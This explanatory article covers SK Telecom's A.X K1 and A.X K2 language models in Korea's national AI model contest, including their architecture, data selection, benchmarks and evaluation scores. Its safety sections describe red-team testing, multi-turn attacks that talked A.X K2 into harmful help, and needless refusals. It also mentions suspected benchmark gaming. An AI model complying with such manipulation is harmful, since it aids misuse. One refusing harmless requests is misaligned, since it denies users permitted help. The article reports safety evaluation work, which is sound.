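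People still disagreed about what independence was for. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University told DigitalToday that the right to modify and operate a model was what mattered. On that view, Naver Cloud had a reasonable case, because its Qwen encoder was also under Apache 2.0. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University thought that a model meant for national infrastructure should carry no risk of technological dependence. Ryu was concerned about teams free-riding on other people's training experience. A permissive licence does little to address that, and it does not guarantee that Alibaba will release its next encoder on the same terms.

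A stricter rule requiring an original architecture might have eliminated every team. In The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy*, an anonymous industry representative said that all five teams appeared to have started from Chinese architectures. In the same article, Lee Jaehui, an SNU computer scientist who is not among the consortium's named professors, called it unreasonable to put too much emphasis on independence when developers routinely learn from one another. A senior ministry official said in late January that teams could use open models but had to demonstrate their own development abilities. The ministry was still clarifying its guidelines in June, according to The Asia Business Daily.

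Nobody at the January briefing raised a further difficulty, which concerns A.X K1's training data. SK Telecom used open models, including its own A.X 4.0, to turn documents into worked reasoning for pre-training. It also used direct answers from open models for fine-tuning. SK Telecom had built A.X 4.0 by further training another developer's model. So although it trained A.X K1's weights from scratch, some of the model's training text came from models that others had trained.

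### The red-team challenge in Barcelona

SK Telecom next entered A.X K1 in a safety contest at the 2026 Mobile World Congress (MWC), a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. The contest used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. On 3 March, about 100 evaluators were to test models from telecom and AI companies for discriminatory answers, information leaks and other risks, and a panel of judges would turn their findings into scores.

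According to DigitalToday (2026), the organisers would not disclose the scores, the rankings or the number of companies taking part, so outsiders cannot use the contest to judge how safe A.X K1 is. The two hosts were SelectStar, a member of SK Telecom's consortium, and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association.

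## A.X K2 and the second stage evaluation

SK Telecom published its technical report on A.X K2 on 30 July 2026, shortly before the ministry's second evaluation. The new model has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in A.X K1, but still uses only 33 billion for each token. Nearly every layer now has 256 experts instead of 192. In each of these layers, a token passes through eight of them, plus one that all tokens share.

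Pre-training took about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. The same estimate as before, six operations per active parameter per token, implies that each B200 sustained about 5.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, compared with 3.0 × 10¹⁴ for the older H200s that trained A.X K1.

### Choosing half of the available text

SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text and enough computing time for roughly half of it. To select documents, the team had a large model grade a sample, then trained a small classifier on those grades. The classifier scored every document from 0 to 4 for educational value and for difficulty. The team set a separate threshold for each subject and lowered it in fields full of rare facts, because a single strict threshold would have removed those facts.

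Training then moved from broad to difficult material. The model first trained on 6.4 trillion tokens selected for educational value, then on 1.4 trillion selected for difficulty as well. The final 0.36 trillion prepared it to handle long texts and included many examples of AI agents performing tasks. SK Telecom gives the total as 8.5 trillion tokens, including post-training. The published counts add up to only about 8.2 trillion, so the company may be counting repeated passes over the fine-tuning data.

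The team could be much more selective with English text than with Korean. For the first stage, it selected 40 percent of the English web text (3.68 trillion of 9.1 trillion tokens) but 82 percent of the Korean text (1.12 trillion of 1.37 trillion). Korean made up about 15 percent of the planned training mixture, half the share that an SK Telecom engineer had given for A.X K1, but the new model's Korean scores still rose.

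SK Telecom credits the improvement to this selection, according to 서 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 독파모 2차 나선 SKT 'A.X K2'…성능 향상 비결은 데이터 '옥석 가리기'*. The selection probably helped, but the company also changed the architecture, fine-tuned on more examples and generated new training text with stronger open models. Comparing the two finished models can't show how much each change contributed.

### Sparse attention

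Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the ones before it. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A.X K2 has a small component, called an indexer, that uses little computation to score the earlier positions and picks 2,048 of them. The full attention mechanism then processes only those, which is about 1.6 percent of the positions in a context of 128K (131,072) tokens.

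This design is only partly SK Telecom's own, although Kim Taeyoon described it that way in the August interview covered by 안. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, the indexer comes from DeepSeek, and the gate that adjusts the attention output comes from another published design. SK Telecom combined the two and found a way to train the indexer with less computation. DeepSeek first taught its indexer to imitate full attention, which required computing full attention over long texts. SK Telecom instead trained its indexer from the start on the indexer's own selections of 2,048 positions.

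Skipping most of the text did not lower the model's score on LongBench, a test of long-document tasks, which was 62.80 before the change and 62.99 after it. On another test, RULER, A.X K2's score still fell as the input grew, from 97.5 with 4K tokens to 92.7 with 128K and 86.6 with 256K.

Kim said that the design let A.X K2 process 67.7 percent more tokens per second than A.X K1 when the input was 120K tokens long. The technical report has no such figure. These are the differences from A.X K1 that it gives:

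| A.X K2 setup | 32K input | 64K input | 120K input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention alone | −18.2% | +2.7% | +35.4% |
| With speculative decoding added | +4.4% | +33.0% | +65.9% |
| With 4-bit weights, without speculative decoding | +37.8% | +69.4% | +123.7% |

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it accepts. A.X K2 gained an average of 2.24 tokens per pass this way. Kim's figure probably includes the gain from this technique, because it is close to 65.9 percent and Kim said the advantage appears once the input exceeds 32K. Without speculative decoding, A.X K2 is still slower than A.X K1 at that length. The 35.4 percent figure is therefore the better guide to the new architecture, although it compares two models of different sizes.

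The 4-bit setup depends on another change, a component called Gated Norm that SK Telecom added to keep extreme values down. When a developer stores weights and activations (the values passed between layers) in four bits each, small blocks of numbers share one scale. If a block contains one value of 100 and fifteen values near 1, the scale has to be so coarse that the smallest non-zero step is about 8, and the values near 1 all round to zero. Gated Norm reduced training speed by about 5 percent. In 4-bit form the model needs 370 gigabytes of memory instead of 646, and its average score on eleven tests fell by less than one point.

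### Benchmark results

SK Telecom compared A.X K2 with six open models. These are some of its scores in thinking mode, next to those of three Chinese rivals:

| Benchmark | Subject | A.X K2 | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26 | Competition mathematics | 97.1 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Apex | Very hard competition problems | 45.8 | 28.1 | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| KMMLU-Pro | Korean professional exams | 80.5 | 78.8 | 76.5 | 73.4 |
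| τ²-Bench Telecom | Customer service by an agent | 98.0 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 85.6 | 89.4 | 86.8 | 91.1 |
| Terminal Bench v2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 36.0 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 65.9 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 9.3 | 16.8 | 29.1 | 21.5 |

Mathematics is A.X K2's clearest strength. Its lead on Apex is large, and although the benchmark has only 12 problems, SK Telecom ran each one eight times. The model also scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, by repeatedly refining its proofs.

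The weak results are awkward because SK Telecom presents A.X K2 as AI that can carry out work, not only answer questions. Terminal Bench and BrowseComp both test whether an agent can complete a task that takes many steps, and A.X K2 came last of the seven models on both. SK Telecom allowed at most ten searches per BrowseComp question, which helps to explain the low scores across all models, but the other models had the same limit. The company blames the small amount of reinforcement learning it did on agent tasks.

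SK Telecom's comparison leaves out the leading American models and GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model. 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나*, noted this after reading all four teams' technical reports. 안, who teaches at Sejong University, thought it proper for a technical report to compare models of similar size and running cost, but criticized the publicity and news reports that then turn "best in its class" into "best in the world". 안 also noted that SK Telecom reported an agent score on τ²-Bench but not on its successor, τ³-Bench, though 안 saw nothing wrong in leading with a strength. The technical report does include a τ³-Bench score for A.X K2, 13.0, but SK Telecom gave τ²-Bench more prominence.

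The scores themselves seem reliable. 안 found that three of the teams had separately tested some of the same foreign models, and their scores matched to within about a point. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, SK Telecom measured 32.1 for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Upstage measured 32.3.

SK Telecom's account of its progress since A.X K1 calls for more caution. The company now reports A.X K1's score on AA-LCR, the long-document test, as 26.0, down from 36.0 in A.X K1's own report. A.X K2 scored 66.0, so the gain is 40 points by the new figure and 30 by the old one. SK Telecom doesn't explain the difference. Stricter marking may be responsible, since the company now counts any answer that reaches the model's length limit as wrong. Some revisions raised A.X K1's scores instead. Its score on τ²-Bench Telecom rose from 58.1 to 86.0, which makes A.X K2's gain look smaller.

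The lower AA-LCR score also appears to explain a figure in SK Telecom's publicity. 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*, reported an improvement of 83.9 percentage points on long-document and agent tests. No test in the technical report shows a gain of that many points, but the relative gains on AA-LCR and τ²-Bench Telecom are 153.8 and 14.0 percent, which average 83.9 percent. With A.X K1's original AA-LCR score, the average would be about 49 percent.

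안 and 서 also give an average gain of 32.2 percentage points across 14 benchmarks, which may be another relative figure. The technical report has percentage scores for both models on 15 tests, and the average gain on those is 18.6 points.

### Safety training

SK Telecom built its safety training on a method from *ESSA*, a paper that Dongcho Park, Yeowon Jung and Sung Jun Cheon presented at a machine learning workshop in July 2026. SK Telecom also lists Cheon as a contributor to A.X K2. Neither the abstract nor SK Telecom's citation gives the three researchers' affiliations, and none of them is among the SNU or KAIST professors named as consortium members. There is no evidence that *ESSA* came from either university, although a student or junior researcher from one of them could be among its authors.

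The name stands for Evolved Safety Specification Alignment. The method is meant to fix two opposite faults: models refuse harmless requests, yet users can still talk them into harmful ones over a long conversation. It works in stages:

1. The researchers write a short constitution in three tiers, which sets priorities and explains how to interpret the rules.
2. A language model drafts and revises compact safety specifications for each pairing of a subject domain with a type of task. Other model-run checks judge the drafts and remove repetition.
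3. A model receives a request along with the matching specification, reasons about how the rules apply, and writes an answer.
4. Developers fine-tune the target model on these examples.

Five domains and ten tasks give 50 specifications, one for each pairing. The pairing matters because the same subject can call for different rules depending on the task. For instance, a request to summarise a news report about a poisoning needs different rules from a request for instructions on how to poison someone. For A.X K2, SK Telecom ran more rounds of revision and added more prompts in English and Korean. It also filtered out answers that refused unnecessarily.

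The company then tested the model with 224 hostile prompts in Korean, which its own annotators had written or collected at an internal event. Most were conversations that built up to a harmful request over several messages. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each attack had succeeded:

| Attack success rate | A.X K1 | A.X K2 | Qwen3.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking mode | 59.4% | 12.1% | 21.9% | 66.1% |
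| Thinking mode | 65.2% | 33.9% | 21.0% | 40.6% |

A.X K2 is much safer than A.X K1 on this test, but the improvement is far smaller in thinking mode. In that mode, attacks still succeeded on 76 of the 224 prompts, including more than half of the requests for help with malicious use. SK Telecom suggests that long reasoning can make a model easier to manipulate, but this doesn't hold for every model, since GLM-5.1 became safer when it reasoned and Qwen3.5 barely changed.

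The training data offers another possible explanation. Safety examples made up about 2 percent of the direct answers in A.X K2's fine-tuning set but only 0.5 percent of the reasoned ones.

The comparison with other developers' models may make A.X K2 look better than it is. SK Telecom used red-teaming prompts in its reinforcement learning, so its model could have been better prepared for the company's own test. A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score, so the test can't show whether ESSA met its other aim of reducing needless refusals.

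### Korean chips and factory trials

SK Telecom also ran A.X K2 on the ATOM-Max, a chip from its partner Rebellions. The chip delivered 7 percent more performance per watt than Nvidia's L40S. The L40S is much less powerful than the B200 that SK Telecom used for its other speed tests, and the company gives no speed for the ATOM-Max. The result shows that the model can run efficiently on Korean hardware, but not that Rebellions chips could replace Nvidia's in a large service.

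KG Steel began testing an agent based on A.X K2 in June 2026. When a production line stops, a worker describes the fault in ordinary Korean, and the agent finds similar past cases and lists what to check first. Jeong Chun-ho, who runs the trial at the company's Dangjin plant, said the agent could cut the time needed to deal with a stoppage by about 30 percent on average (홍, 2026, *KG스틸, SKT 독자 AI모델로 설비 오류 대응 30% 줄였다*).

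This customer's estimate is encouraging, but 홍 gives no data to support it. The factory uses a smaller model derived from A.X K2 because the full one would need too many GPUs. KG Steel planned to decide on permanent use after the trial ended in October.

An agent like this has to handle mistakes in old records. SK Telecom tested that with 836 questions on Korean manufacturing, some of which had no valid answer. A.X K2 scored 69.0, the best of six models, partly because it more often flagged questions as unanswerable. When the researchers supplied a document with a false claim, its score fell to 41.4, still the highest of the six. SK Telecom calls this problem its priority for further work.

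### The August 2026 evaluation

Four teams took part in the second evaluation. Motif Technologies had filled the vacancy left by the first one. According to 안, it built its Motif 3 model in about five months with around 30 staff and about 700 GPUs. LG AI Research entered K-EXAONE 2.0 and Upstage entered Solar Open2.

The ministry kept the 40-35-25 split between benchmarks, experts and users but changed what went into each part (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). Of the benchmark points, 25 now came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and 15 from the National Information Society Agency's own tests. Ten outside experts gave up to 15 of their 35 points for a model's wider impact. Of the user points, 15 came from 49 heads of AI start-ups and 10 from members of the public, who voted for the first time.

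About 1,400 people applied to be public evaluators. The ministry drew 200 at random, with quotas for age and sex, and 185 of them completed the evaluation after tests held from 8 to 11 August.

On 18 August the ministry announced that Motif was out. It withheld the ranking at first, then published every team's scores on 27 August after Motif asked for them and the others agreed. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the results:

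| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

SK Telecom came first overall despite scoring below average on the international index, the AAII. It had the best score on the agency's tests, 13.4 out of 15, which leaves 8.8 out of 25 for the AAII, compared with an average of 9.48 and 11.9 for Motif. SK Telecom made up the difference with its scores from users, and the start-up heads liked its model best. The ministry also praised its large-scale commercial use, where a mobile operator with millions of customers was always likely to have an advantage over a small start-up.

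Lee reported that Motif 3 scored 47 on the AAII itself, ranking tenth in the world and highest among models from outside the United States and China. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had fallen behind on usability and practical application.

Ryu also said that no single part of the evaluation was decisive, but the published scores make that hard to accept. Without the 25 points for users, Motif would have come second with 51.7 and LG AI Research last with 50.1.

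Ryu's claim that the public vote had not changed the outcome was better supported. The ministry published the average public score, 7.03, and the highest, LG's 7.6. SK Telecom's score works out at 7.5. Since Upstage can't have scored above 7.6, Motif must have received at least 5.4. Without the public points, Motif would have at most 60.4, still below LG's 61.4.

### Criticism and the ministry's reply

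Before the result, critics had raised the possibility of "benchmaxing", or tuning a model to the known questions or format of a test. The ministry raised this with Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. Ryu said the ministry had also checked through the expert review and had not let the issue affect the scores, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*.

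서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, collected the views of several other critics, who objected to the method itself. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University thought that global benchmarks were a poor test of whether a model suits Korea's factories, language, culture and security needs. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University wanted the AAII to serve as a pass mark or count for 20 to 30 percent of the score, so that public money would not go towards climbing a foreign leaderboard. The AAII already counted for 25 points out of 100, which was arguably within that range.

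The complaint about usability is more serious, because usability is the reason Motif lost its place. Lee wanted the ministry to measure it with reproducible figures, such as response times and running costs, instead of impressions. Park Seung-hee of the data company Nara Knowledge Information pointed out that users also react to the interface and tools around a model. A better website could therefore have raised a team's score without any improvement in the model.

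The ministry replied that it had settled the criteria over several rounds of talks with the teams, and that none had objected to the final version before the evaluation. This is a reasonable defence against a charge of unfairness, since Motif knew the rules, but it doesn't address the concern that the user scores may have measured the wrong thing.

### The final stage

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are now competing for two places. The government supports each team with about 1,000 B200 chips. This support is worth some 40 billion won per team over six months, or 120 billion won in total.

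The August reports disagreed about when the contest would end. Herald Economy's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) gave the end of 2026, while 박's *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (2026) gave early 2027. The later date matches the schedule reported in October, which puts the final selection in February 2027, so the selection was still pending in early December 2026.

In August the ministry had not settled the scoring for this stage and planned to consult the three teams first. LG AI Research intends to make its model more competitive with the world's best, and Upstage wants more people to use its model through the web portal Daum. SK Telecom said it would focus on results that other Korean AI developers could share.
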